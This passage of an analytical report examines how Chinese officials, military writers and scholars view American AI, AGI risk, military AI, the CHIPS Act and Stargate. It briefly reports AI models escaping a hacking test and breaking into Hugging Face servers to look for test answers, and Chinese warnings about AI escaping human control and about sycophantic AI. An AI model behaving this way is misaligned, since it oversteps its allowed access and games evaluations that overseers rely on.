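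The article has little formal authority. Its English translator found no follow-up, as military writers moved on to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models. Still, Hu's standing makes the article hard to dismiss as idle speculation about the future. At least one well-placed officer was thinking seriously about losing a war to AGI before most of the events that now make the idea seem less remote.

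Rong and Hu's article is also unusually clear that it is about AGI. The Chinese term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, but Rong and Hu give it only once and then write "AGI" in English letters. Johnson argued in 2025 that the Party-state already considered general intelligence "both attainable and necessary". The translator objects that much of Johnson's evidence comes from documents that use the Chinese term, and that most of these make better sense if it means general-purpose AI.

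### Statements since June 2026

In June 2026 the older view of AI was still easy to find in Party journals. Yang Jianlei, writing in *Hongqi Wengao*, called AI a general-purpose technology and, in Marxist terms, a new "production tool". Yang denied that it was another kind of mind and warned that treating it as one could lead to strategic misjudgement.

Xi's speech in Shanghai on 17 July put more weight on safety. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, he called for early-warning and emergency systems to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". But the commentary on the speech that the *Qiushi* website published two days later was mainly about applying AI in industry, and it listed familiar dangers such as biased algorithms and data abuse.

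That same month, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for material about the test. On 24 July Zhong Yan wrote on the *Qiushi* website that a long-held fear had come true, and compared the models to a student who breaks out of the exam room to search the teacher's office for the answers. Zhong wrote that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk and not science fiction. Zhong also blamed America's market-led approach to AI, so the incident was useful to Chinese propaganda as well as alarming.

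Some Chinese academics also came to see AI as more than a tool. In August Tang Shiqi, dean of international studies at Peking University, wrote that AI had already overtaken the best human brains at logical thinking. Tang thought AI still lagged far behind in creativity, but left open whether it always would.

In September, American executives called for slower AI development, and the reaction in China was cool. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, wrote in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing more immediately feared people using AI to tear society apart. Her *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reported that Beijing had dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. An official could say this either because he thinks superintelligence is a fantasy or because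 he takes it seriously and suspects that Americans want China to stop first.

After Xi's state visit to Washington that month, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Xi and Trump had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". But China's Foreign Ministry spokesperson said only that China "respects" the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Since the Trump administration uses the phrase for all AI, even full agreement would not show whether Xi expects machines to surpass people.

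The biggest change came on 16 November, in a *Qiushi* article signed Qing Yuan, which may be a pen name. Qing wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraint, and warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". The article quotes Xi several times, but he is not quoted for the warning about survival, and some readers treat it as the journal's own view.

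An intelligence explosion is the main premise of the argument for a decisive lead, so it matters that the Party's main theoretical journal now prints it as a serious possibility. But the danger Qing describes is AI escaping everyone's control, which would give no country dominance. Qing makes the usual complaints about export controls and exclusive clubs. Qing also cites World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries have 87 per cent of large models, and treats this as a problem of fairness. The article does not mention the famous mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026, which are better evidence that machines could speed up research than any break-in is.

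The article does not mention an American monopoly, but that is only weak evidence that Party leaders consider one impossible, because a Party journal has little reason to tell its readers that the United States might win permanently.

The government's treatment of Chinese companies may be more revealing. On 7 July Reuters reported that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Yet Moonshot released Kimi K3 openly that month, apparently without close official scrutiny. A government that expected a small lead to become decisive would be unlikely to let a company release its best model for Americans to use. However, Kimi K3 was slightly behind the American frontier, so releasing it did little to weaken China's position in the race. If Beijing also allowed the open release of a model ahead of every American one, that would be much stronger evidence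 that it does not believe a decisive lead is possible.

Chinese developers have become more open about automating their own research. By November, Zhipu, another leading developer, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". According to jacquesthibs, Chinese companies now tend to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they expect machines to match people but not to make the much larger leap that would render a lead decisive.

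One exception is a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer, that spread widely in China in September. Liu asked readers to guess what society would look like if Anthropic "controlled the world's most advanced AI forever", and argued that everyone should have cheap, open access to the best models. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu as feeling forced to join a "cruel arms race" because other companies would go ahead anyway. Liu feared an American company, not the American government, and has no official standing. But a ChinaTalk writer observed that the people who know enough to brief China's leaders about AI are also competing in the race, so fears like Liu's could reach those leaders.

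## How the Chinese military press reads American military AI

Chinese officers have reason to worry about American AI even if they don't believe in superintelligence, because they may one day fight forces that use it. The articles they write for one another are therefore a good place to look for fear. Those articles contain three claims: American military AI is dangerous, America is ahead, and China should copy it. An officer can believe any one of these without the others, and they are not equally good evidence of a security dilemma.

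### Articles from 1988 to 2022

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines every article in CNKI, China's largest academic database, whose title contains both "intelligent" (*zhineng*) and "military" (*junshi*). The 140 articles were published between 1988 and 2022 and contain more than 800,000 Chinese characters. The study combines a reading of each article with software that counts words and shows which ones appear side by side. Most of the articles' writers were officers, defence engineers, policy analysts or academics, and most worked at military institutes, universities and companies.

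Ninety of the articles mention the United States, which they name more often than all other countries combined. They express both fear and admiration. The writers measured China's progress against America's and worried that the gap was widening. They also treated the American armed forces as a model, and closely followed their policies, ideas and even terminology. Some thought China was also behind Israel and Russia in using military AI in practice.

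The earliest article, from 1988, discussed American software for military decisions and said China should "have some sense of urgency". Interest stayed low until 2015. In late 2014, US Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel had announced the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to keep the US armed forces ahead of their rivals through new technology. Many Chinese strategists thought it was meant to preserve America's advantage over China and Russia through AI. Wang Li, of the defence company China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that Washington was trying to widen the gap with potential opponents. Wang warned that "being backward means being under the control of others" and that China urgently needed to catch up.

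The next shock came in 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean who was one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Hu Xiaofeng, the wargaming expert who later wrote about war with AGI, co-wrote the most cited and most downloaded of the 140 articles, which analyses how AlphaGo worked and what armies could do with the technology. In another article that year, Hu discussed intelligentization, the PLA's term for rebuilding its forces and operations around AI. He thought an army could make up for old equipment by buying new equipment, and could gradually catch up in information technology. But with AI, he wrote, "once we can't catch up, we may never catch up," because a war might not leave enough time.

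DeepMind did not build AlphaGo to threaten China. If a program for playing Go could alarm Chinese officers, American assurances that a project is civilian will probably not calm them.

Later in 2016 the White House published two reports on AI, which many Chinese strategists took as a sign that Washington was making AI a national strategy. China published its own national plan in July 2017. *The US Factor* treats the plan as an imitation, citing analysts who found close similarities between the documents. But it notes that Chinese AI initiatives began before 2016, so the American reports may have shaped the plan without prompting it.

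A few writers urged caution, though most of the others wanted China to hurry. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that bringing AI into the PLA based on a vague idea of its prospects could cause "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

The selection method probably exaggerates how much Chinese specialists think about America. An article with both words in its title is likely to be a general survey that compares countries. An engineer's paper on sonar would usually lack one of the words, and so would many essays on "intelligentized warfare". The sample also contains no classified or internal documents, so it doesn't give the PLA's official position. It ends in 2022, too early to include much reaction to that October's chip controls. But CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, which draws on 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022, supports the picture of self-doubt, since it describes many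 difficulties Chinese defence experts saw in their own country's military AI.

### The AI Acceleration Strategy

In its AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon told the armed forces to become an "AI-first" force. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* describes the strategy's seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, uses AI agents to manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying it out. Another, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with outside innovators, and GenAI.mil lets staff across the department experiment with AI models. Each service and command had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow quickly after these. A "barrier removal board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law, including rules on testing.

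The FPRI essay presents all this as a response to China, which it describes as better at spreading new technology through its forces. It expresses hope that the strategy will let America "leapfrog China". Chinese military writers use the same language about the United States.

PLA Daily discussed the strategy by name on 12 October in *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系* (AI Reshapes the Command Support System of Modern Warfare), an article by Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu (2026) of the PLA's National Defense University. Li and Ji say American forces have moved from separate algorithms to a whole system of AI agents, data platforms and large models. Their examples are GenAI.mil, Agent Network and a tool that searches public sources for intelligence and feeds it into Maven, an American command system. They also describe an American system that, in the war with Iran, directed several types of drone at once for reconnaissance,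 jamming and attack.

Chinese military press articles on American military AI read much like a trade journal. They cover Ukrainian, Russian, Israeli, British, French and German systems in much the same way, and end by urging readers to keep up with the trend. One article does use the phrase "worth being vigilant about", but about Japan, not the United States. Japan wants to give its forces an "AI staff officer", a project with a budget of about 100 million yen, less than a million dollars. The article came out a few weeks after Xi's state visit to Washington, so the choice of target may reflect diplomacy more than a judgement about which army is more dangerous.

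In *U.S. Military Development in 2025*, Fan Gaoyue (2026), a former chief specialist at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, interprets the same strategy as a sign of weakness. He lists the AI strategy among several documents that in his view show a "realistic recognition of America's relatively declining strength" and a prudent wish to avoid direct conflict with China. Yet he also reports a defence budget of more than $1 trillion and a shift to "wartime speed" in military reform. Fan has left the academy and was writing in English for foreign readers, so his article is weak evidence of what serving officers think. It does show that someone who knows the PLA well can take the strategy for a retreat.

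American officials give the more suspicious readers plenty to quote. In April the Department of the Air Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance* announced plans to "maintain air and space dominance from the boardroom to the battlefield", in line with the January strategy.

Translation can make an American announcement sound more military than it was. On 19 September President Trump wrote on social media that he would create an "AI Force" and appoint someone to run AI policy. Xinhua translated the name as *rengong zhineng budui*, and *budui* normally means troops. Xinhua correctly reported that the post was mainly about the AI industry, which Trump promised not to stifle and thought might grow to 25 per cent of the American economy. But the military channel of China.com, a commercial website, presented the news as the American armed forces speeding up their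 move to AI. The website has no official authority, though its headlines may reach many more people than PLA Daily does.

The Chinese military press covers drones as practically as it covers command systems. In September PLA Daily published *美军加速推进反无人机能力建设* (The US Military Speeds Up Its Counter-Drone Build-up), about a Pentagon task force that took charge of defences against small drones in August 2025. The article opens by explaining how the task force combined scattered efforts and now runs testing, exercises and equipment supply. Chinese officers could use this description as a guide to organising their own defences.

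### The war with Iran and the dispute with Anthropic

The war with Iran gave Chinese officers a chance to see American military AI in use. In April 2026 PLA Daily called it a "turning point", according to Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*. The newspaper's commentary said AI had been used at every stage of operations for the first time, from analysing intelligence and finding targets to planning attacks and assessing the results. It called AI a "core engine" that was reshaping warfare and the global strategic landscape, and told the PLA to adopt it faster. The main priority was software that tracks an enemy in real time, warns of threats and predicts the enemy's intentions.

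A month earlier, the Ministry of National Defence had drawn a very different lesson. On 11 March, its spokesman Jiang Bin was asked about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI and had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. According to China Daily (2026), he said that people must keep control of all AI weapons. He warned against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" and said that the world of *The Terminator* could one day become real.

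Jiang also said that China opposes using a lead in AI to seek *juedui junshi baquan*, or "absolute military hegemony". The English version quoted in TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* has "absolute military dominance". This comes closer to accusing the United States of seeking dominance than the Commerce Ministry's complaints about chips and distillation do, but Jiang presented it as a principle and did not name the United States in that sentence. He was also answering a question that invited criticism of the Pentagon, and he would probably have criticized it whether or not his superiors were afraid.

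The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, according to Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world*. Chinese experts mostly treated the dispute as a warning about the technology. In China Daily, experts said that rushing AI into lethal weapons could start a global arms race (Yang, 2026, *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*). Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University said that language models were still seriously deficient in predictability, stability and security (Fudan Development Institute, *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*).

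On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks. *Drawing the Line* (2026), from another Fudan centre, discusses the agreements. They would have weakened any hope in Beijing that American companies would restrain the Pentagon. They also made it harder to say which American AI companies were purely civilian.

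One exchange that spring resembled a security-dilemma spiral. In early March a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about Pentagon talks with AI companies on tools that would search China's power grids for weaknesses to exploit in a conflict. The reporter quoted a person familiar with the Pentagon's thinking, who called the plan "a response to what's coming out of China". Spokesperson Mao Ning replied, in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), that America had long been "the leading source of instability in cyberspace". If both were sincere, each side blamed the other for its own preparations, but an aggressor would use the same excuse.

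### What the PLA writes about its own plans

In a March 2026 RAND study, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025. They used 16 academic journals in which PLA researchers often publish, as well as newspapers, broadcasts and officers' public statements.

Most of the research concerned "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. PLA engineers were working on recognising radar signals, tracking ships, guiding missiles and dividing targets among a swarm of drones. PLA Daily published one or two articles a month on using AI to speed up these steps. Fewer articles dealt with logistics, such as automated warehouses and predicting when equipment will fail.

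The articles focused much more on practical concerns than on danger from America. The PLA lacked realistic combat data, many commanders understood AI poorly, and an enemy could plant backdoors or feed the software false signals. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology did warn in 2024 that autonomous weapons would make "an individual hegemonic country" readier to intervene abroad, because it would have less to lose. In February 2025 the PLA used one of its official social media accounts to attack Google for loosening its limits on military AI and to tell the United States not to open "Pandora's box".

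The review also found ambition. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the same university, wrote that China should use AI to create "a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries". Wang and colleagues conclude that the PLA sees AI as a rare chance to leapfrog the United States. Fear might also lead an army to seek such an advantage.

Wang and colleagues found little PLA writing about escalation or AI escaping human control, which Western specialists often discuss. They suggest that PLA researchers may not be interested, may write about these subjects only in internal journals, or may leave them to civilians. Newspapers in 2026 discussed such risks somewhat more. In PLA Daily, Li and Ji warned that the faster algorithms work, the more harm a misjudgement does, so people must check the results.

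The study has its own limitations. For many papers, Wang and colleagues could obtain only an abstract or summary, and they had no good way to judge which papers mattered. They found real examples of AI in PLA logistics and training, but only concepts for using it to speed up decisions in combat. Papers on radar or missile guidance, like the PLA's procurement requests, also reveal very little about motive.

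PLA Daily does not treat a technical lead as decisive. Its article *军规先于算法* (Military Rules before Algorithms), published on 1 October 2026, called AI the strategic high ground of great-power competition, but argued that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war only when armies also changed their organisation, tactics and command. In June the newspaper had called AI that bends facts to please its users a "severe threat", as Liu (2026) reported in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. An officer who accepts these arguments can admit that American AI is better and still expect the PLA to compete with American forces.

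China's practice may not match Jiang Bin's insistence on human control. PLA Daily has long carried the promise that AI will not replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the promise can be kept. In August the website InternetUA reported on an article by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University. Zhu wanted algorithms to draw up the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time.

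The most authoritative recent statement on Chinese military AI reveals little about motive. *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026) reports that Xi told the Politburo on 30 July that the PLA should use more unmanned and intelligent technology and gradually build an "intelligent military system". In the reported remarks, Xi justified this by the need to protect China's sovereignty, security and development interests, and did not mention the United States.

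### Danger, lead and imitation

The table sorts some of these texts by message. The selection is not representative, and "not prominent" means only that the message is not a main theme.

| Text | Main readers | America is dangerous | America is ahead | China should copy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu Xiaofeng, 2016 | Chinese specialists | Implied | Yes | Yes |
| Wang Li, 2017 | Chinese specialists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
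| Defence university researchers, 2024 | Chinese specialists | Yes | Not prominent | Not prominent |
| Jiang Bin, March 2026 | Foreign and Chinese public | Yes | Implied | No |
| PLA Daily on Iran, April 2026 | The PLA | Not prominent | Yes | Yes |
| Fan, May 2026 | Foreigners | Partly | In decline | Not prominent |
| Li and Ji, October 2026 | The PLA | Not prominent | Implied | Yes |

In 2026 the government spokesman stressed danger, while the army's newspaper told soldiers to learn from American success. The newspaper's milder tone is only weak evidence that officers are not mainly afraid, because editors who want soldiers to adopt AI have little reason to frighten them, and soldiers hardly need reminding that the American armed forces are dangerous.

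On its own, the claim that America is dangerous is weak evidence of a security dilemma, because officials make it routinely and even a sincere writer might mean that America is greedy. The claim that America is ahead is weaker evidence still. Chinese writers said the same about Russia, a partner of China, so a writer who says China is behind may be applying a professional standard rather than describing a threat.

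Copying another army is weak evidence of fearing it, because armies copy whatever works. Japan modelled its army on Germany's in the 1880s without expecting a German attack.

The messages are the best evidence of a security dilemma when a writer joins them into one argument: America is pulling ahead, this makes China unsafe, so China must arm. Wang Li argued this openly in 2017, and Hu came close in 2016. Both were writing for other Chinese specialists, years before the chip controls, so they had little reason to write for effect in Washington. But they worked in fields that would gain from more spending on AI, which gave them a reason to exaggerate.

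Even these two describe only the Chinese side of a security dilemma. The researchers who warned about a "hegemonic country" expected its autonomous weapons to start an arms race, but the passage does not discuss how China's might look from abroad. This resembles the assumption Jervis described, that one's own good intentions are obvious. *The US Factor* covers both sides and concludes that anxiety in each country is driving the other to invest more.

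Imitation can keep a buildup going even without much fear. If the PLA builds its own version of Agent Network because the American one worked, the Pentagon will still see a new Chinese threat and may speed up in response. Reassuring Beijing about American intentions would do little to stop this. *The US Factor* suggests that Washington could use China's tendency to imitate by setting a good example, such as keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons. But Chinese officers could just as easily copy the American board that waives testing rules.

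## How China has read the CHIPS Act and American AI infrastructure projects

China's response to the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 is a clearer test of what troubles Beijing than its response to military AI, because the act both subsidizes companies that make chips in the United States and limits what those companies may build in China. Beijing would object to the subsidies if it mainly feared American strength, and to the limits if it mainly minded being excluded.

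The CHIPS Act provides $52.7 billion for chip research, manufacturing and training, and aims to reduce American dependence on Asian factories (Evertiq, *China says US CHIPS Act is a threat to trade*, 2022). About $39 billion of this is for attracting chipmakers such as Taiwan's TSMC (Bloomberg Law, *China Begins Probe Into US Chip Grants, Alleged Dumping*, 2025).

Companies that take CHIPS Act subsidies must accept conditions known as guardrails. They may not expand their advanced chipmaking in China for ten years, China Daily reported when President Biden signed the Act. The Commerce Department's final rule of September 2023 counts adding more than 5 per cent to an advanced plant's capacity as expansion, but allows plants for older types of chip to grow by up to 10 per cent. The department can take back the whole subsidy from a company that breaks the rules.

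Washington could want guardrails for a defensive reason. A $5 billion subsidy for a plant in America can free up $5 billion of the company's own money for a plant in China, so without a guardrail American taxpayers might indirectly pay for Chinese factories. Still, a government that only wanted secure supplies would need such a rule less than one that also wanted to slow China down.

### What the ministries objected to

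On 28 July 2022, the day after the Senate passed the CHIPS Act, Foreign Ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian complained that "certain provisions" restrained normal scientific cooperation. But he said it was up to the United States how to develop itself, CGTN (2022) reported.

His colleague Wang Wenbin responded similarly on 10 August, the day after Biden signed the Act. Wang called American development "the US's own business", according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on August 10, 2022*. He criticised the Act's "huge subsidies" and its limits on companies' investment in China, and said it would distort supply chains. He used his harshest phrase, "economic coercion", to describe its "so-called 'protection measures'".

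In other answers that day, Wang said that an American missile-defence system in South Korea clearly undermined China's "strategic security interest". He also defended the military drills around Taiwan and the suspension of climate talks with Washington, both of which followed House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to the island. He said only that the CHIPS Act threatened China's "legitimate development interests", and he announced no countermeasure. The ministry was therefore willing to use the language of security that day but did not apply it to the CHIPS Act, although almost any chip law would have seemed minor in the middle of a crisis over Taiwan.

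The Commerce Ministry drew the distinction more sharply that month. Its spokesperson Shu Jueting called the subsidies a "typical differentiated industry support policy" and the clauses restricting business in China "discriminatory", according to Global Times' *Chinese ministry says US chip law violates international trade rules*. Shine's *China strongly opposes U.S. chips bill* reported that she wanted Washington to carry out the law in line with World Trade Organization rules, which is a milder demand than repeal.

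In March 2024 another Commerce Ministry spokesperson, He Yadong, said some American measures were forcing companies "to abandon China and choose the United States" (CGTN's *China says U.S. subsidies, tax incentives for domestic chip sector are 'discriminatory'* (2024)). As a description of the guardrails, this is an exaggeration, since recipients may keep their existing plants in China.

Beijing's most direct attack on the subsidies themselves came in January 2025, when the Commerce Ministry announced an investigation into American exports of mature chips, the older types used in cars and household appliances rather than to train AI. The ministry said American companies were selling these chips in China at low prices and harming domestic producers, according to DW. China's semiconductor industry association blamed Biden's subsidies, Global Times reported. This is an ordinary trade complaint,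 one that American and European companies often make about China. It may also have been a way to retaliate, because the announcement came three days after Biden imposed worldwide licensing of AI chips.

Later in 2025 the Commerce Ministry opened a broader investigation into American discrimination against China's chip industry. In *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Initiation of an Anti-Discrimination Investigation*, the spokesperson accused Washington of "containment and suppression", giving as examples export controls and the Section 301 investigations that the United States uses to justify tariffs. The spokesperson did not mention the CHIPS Act's subsidies or guardrails. The examples were not a complete list, but the guardrails probably mattered less by then, because export controls already made it hard for anyone to expand an advanced plant in China.

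Beijing's statements suggest that it minds exclusion more than American factories, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because officials who feared the factories might have said much the same. China subsidises its own chipmakers heavily, so its officials cannot easily condemn subsidies in principle. They would also find it awkward to admit fearing American factories while insisting that nothing could hold China back.

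### Stargate in dollars and gigawatts

Unlike CHIPS Act subsidies, American data centres come with no conditions about China, so they show how Chinese observers react to American strength alone. The best known are part of Stargate, the venture of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. President Trump introduced it in January 2025 as "a new American company that will invest $500 billion at least", according to a transcript from The American Presidency Project.

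OpenAI originally committed to secure 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States by 2029, with each gigawatt roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), it announced that it had already passed the target, having added more than 3 gigawatts in 90 days. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) explains that this figure counts signed contracts. OpenAI now uses the name Stargate for all its data-centre plans.

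Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, surveyed Stargate's seven American sites and found more than 9 gigawatts planned but only about 0.6 operating, at Abilene in Texas. The full 9 gigawatts would match New York City's peak electricity demand and could run the equivalent of 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, as much AI computing power as the whole world had at the end of 2025.

OpenAI's plans have kept growing. In July 2026 it announced a $30 billion site in Georgia that would use 3.2 gigawatts (Collins, 2026, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*). In August it signed a 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio with at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure, including a $33 billion power plant. Deutscher (2026) adds in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* that the site may hold Nvidia chips worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The first 800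 megawatts should come online in 2028, and construction will continue until 2032.

These plans could still fail. Nvidia has guaranteed the first 4.25 gigawatts of the Ohio project, which suggests SoftBank's lenders did not want to rely on OpenAI alone. In November, Texas approved a gas plant of about 2.6 gigawatts for another OpenAI campus, but the state's governor-elect had promised to pause all data-centre permits, according to Thomas (2026) in the Cleanview newsletter.

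### Alarm and imitation

China's Foreign Ministry held a press briefing the day after Trump introduced Stargate. The transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on January 22, 2025*, contains 16 questions on subjects including tariffs, TikTok and the Panama Canal, but none about Stargate. Chinese state media asked several of them, so the ministry could probably have arranged a question about Stargate if it had been eager to respond. But this was only one day's briefing, and Trump had just threatened new tariffs.

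A study for China's Ministry of Science and Technology took Stargate much more seriously. In Li and Yang (2025), *Challenge and Enlightenment of the US "Stargate Project"*, two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences describe the project as a long-term strategy to build AGI and keep America ahead. They write that it gives AI the same priority as defence projects and explicitly aims to compete with and confront China. The Chinese abstract says the purpose is to consolidate America's position as technological *bazhu*, which can mean a hegemon or simply the dominant player, while the English abstract uses "technology leader".

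Li Shushu and Yang Guoliang also say Stargate includes multi-year government contracts, limits on foreign investors' board seats and a system of ethical rules. A private company that builds data centres has no power to do most of this. But multi-year contracts and defence-level priority were part of the "Manhattan Project" for AGI that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed to Congress in 2024. They may have confused Stargate with the commission's proposal. If so, officials who commissioned advice on an American construction project received a description of something much closer to a bid for dominance.

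They worry that China will face tighter export controls, lose market share and talented researchers, and have to follow American technical standards. They also fear that the United States will use AI to steal data from Chinese networks. Although they think Stargate's aim is AGI, they do not discuss what a country with AGI could do to a country without it.

Li and Yang list export controls first, as the most direct threat from Stargate, and write that the project has tightened them further. But Stargate is a project to build data centres, and the controls they describe are a separate policy. Biden's Commerce Department announced those worldwide licensing rules eight days before Stargate.

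They also admire the project. They say it shows the value of "concentrating strength to do big things", a stock phrase Chinese officials use for the advantages of their own system, and that China can borrow the model. They recommend more public money for AI research, closer work between companies and universities, and continued investment in "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a national programme that builds data centres in China's west, where energy is cheaper, to serve the crowded east.

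In *美国能否打开"星际之门"存在变数* (Whether America Can Open the "Stargate" Is Uncertain), published in the Chinese-language *Global Times* in February 2025, Zhu Shuai similarly suspected that Stargate's ultimate purpose was to strengthen America's technological advantage and dominate the setting of AI standards. Zhu expected Washington to restrict exports further, but doubted that the project's announced $500 billion would materialize, noting that Elon Musk, then in the Trump administration, doubted it too.

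### Doubts about the money

By May 2025, Stargate's slow start had strengthened doubts about the project. Li Zheng is deputy director of the American institute at CICIR, the same think tank as Li Yan. In *"星际之门"困局需合作才能解* (2025) (Only Cooperation Can Solve Stargate's Difficulties), he wrote that investment was far behind expectations and that Trump's tariffs were raising the cost of data centres by 5 to 15 per cent. He argued that Stargate, unlike the Manhattan Project, had to earn a continuing return from customers and therefore needed foreign markets, but other countries might retaliate against American technology companies because of the tariffs.

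Li Zheng also questioned whether spending more would keep America ahead. Like Li Yan, he contrasted AI with nuclear technology, where the country that invested most tended to stay ahead. The technical approach to AI had changed several times in a few years, and DeepSeek had just shown a cheaper way to build good models. On this view, a project of Stargate's size could be enormously expensive without giving anyone dominance.

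He was too pessimistic about demand, since OpenAI met its target for contracts less than a year later. It is harder to say whether he was also wrong about scale. China's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in July 2026, but most of Stargate's planned computing power did not yet exist, so the project could hardly have widened the gap by then.

Joe Tsai, the chair of Alibaba, suspected a bubble. He told an investment conference in Hong Kong in March 2025 that the American investment figures "astounded" him and that people were "investing ahead of the demand", Fortune (2025) reported. Tsai runs a competitor of the American companies and was speaking to investors, so his remark is weak evidence of what Chinese officials think. But someone who expects a bubble assumes the builders are chasing profit, and so has less reason to suspect a plan for domination.

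Electricity gave Chinese readers another reason for calm. An August 2025 article in Fortune China, translated from English, described an American technology analyst's surprise that people in China's AI industry took their power supply for granted. In the United States, the weak grid was holding data centres back. Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies had earlier summarised for Chinese readers a British analysis that treated Stargate as part of an energy problem that China and Europe also faced.

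Cai Cuihong of Fudan University gave a measured account of the protests against American data centres in an August 2026 interview with Guancha.cn. She said residents were worried about water, noise, electricity bills and jobs. In her view, they might well support American AI while refusing to bear the burdens of a nearby data centre whose profits went elsewhere.

Some Americans blamed China for the protests. Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor, said on Fox News that Chinese money was behind opposition groups in Utah, and later admitted that he had no evidence. China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) took this as a sign that American politicians would rather blame China than face a stronger competitor. In a small example of the security dilemma, Americans mistook a local dispute over resources for interference by a rival.

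### China's own subsidies and data centres

China may find American chip subsidies and data centre projects less alarming because it has subsidised chips and planned data centres itself for years. Its state chip investment fund, the Big Fund, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion) for its third round in 2024, nearly as much as the CHIPS Act provides. The Big Fund buys shares in companies and the CHIPS Act mostly gives grants, but the American government's stake in Intel has made the two systems more alike.

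China's closest equivalent to Stargate is a data-centre cluster in the eastern city of Wuhu, where 15 companies, including Huawei, have built facilities. OODA Loop describes it as part of an effort to organise China's scattered data centres. It also cites Epoch AI's estimates of each country's computing power, to which the table adds S&P Global's electricity figures and the grid spending from the Peking University summary.

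| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main state funding for chips | $52.7 billion (2022 Act) | About $47.5 billion (2024 round) |
| Best-known data-centre project | $500 billion promised | $37 billion |
| Share of the world's AI computing power | About 75% | 15% |
| Share of the world's data-centre power | 39% | 22% |
| Spending on the electricity grid | At least $1 trillion needed | More than $800 billion planned over six years |

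The two countries are close in state funding for chips but far apart in computing power for AI. China does better on electricity because that row covers all data centres, including those that store files or run websites. Most of the American money is private. Cai cites a Stanford estimate that private investment in AI in 2025 was about 23 times as large in the United States as in China, though she notes that this excludes Chinese government funds.

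Chinese planners know that their own large projects serve national goals and may assume that American ones do too, which can make the United States look worse to them. Li and Yang, as well as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, treated a private venture as a state programme. Trump took part in its launch and helped with permits, which made the mistake easier to make. Kot suspects Americans of a similar mistake when they assume that every Chinese technology company serves the army.

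Apparent imitation can also feed suspicion of China. A few days after Stargate's launch, news broke of the Bank of China's 1 trillion yuan for AI companies. TechPowerUp's *The Empire Strikes Back* (2025) presented it as China's plan to rival the American project, but a bank is very unlikely to have prepared such a programme in less than a week.

The American policies that Chinese officials and writers call hostile are mostly those that restrict China. China Daily's August 2026 article describes Washington's "three-pronged containment strategy" as limits on advanced chips, chipmaking and cloud computing. The list does not include factory subsidies or data centres, even though the article responded to a dispute about data centres. Zhu's worry about standards is an exception, because American companies could gain control of standards just by building and selling more.

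None of these Chinese texts discusses AI systems doing AI research inside a data centre, the danger that Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to watch for and sabotage. Chinese intelligence agencies may well be looking for signs of it at Abilene, but they would not publish what they found.

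## How mainland China describes TSMC's factories in Arizona

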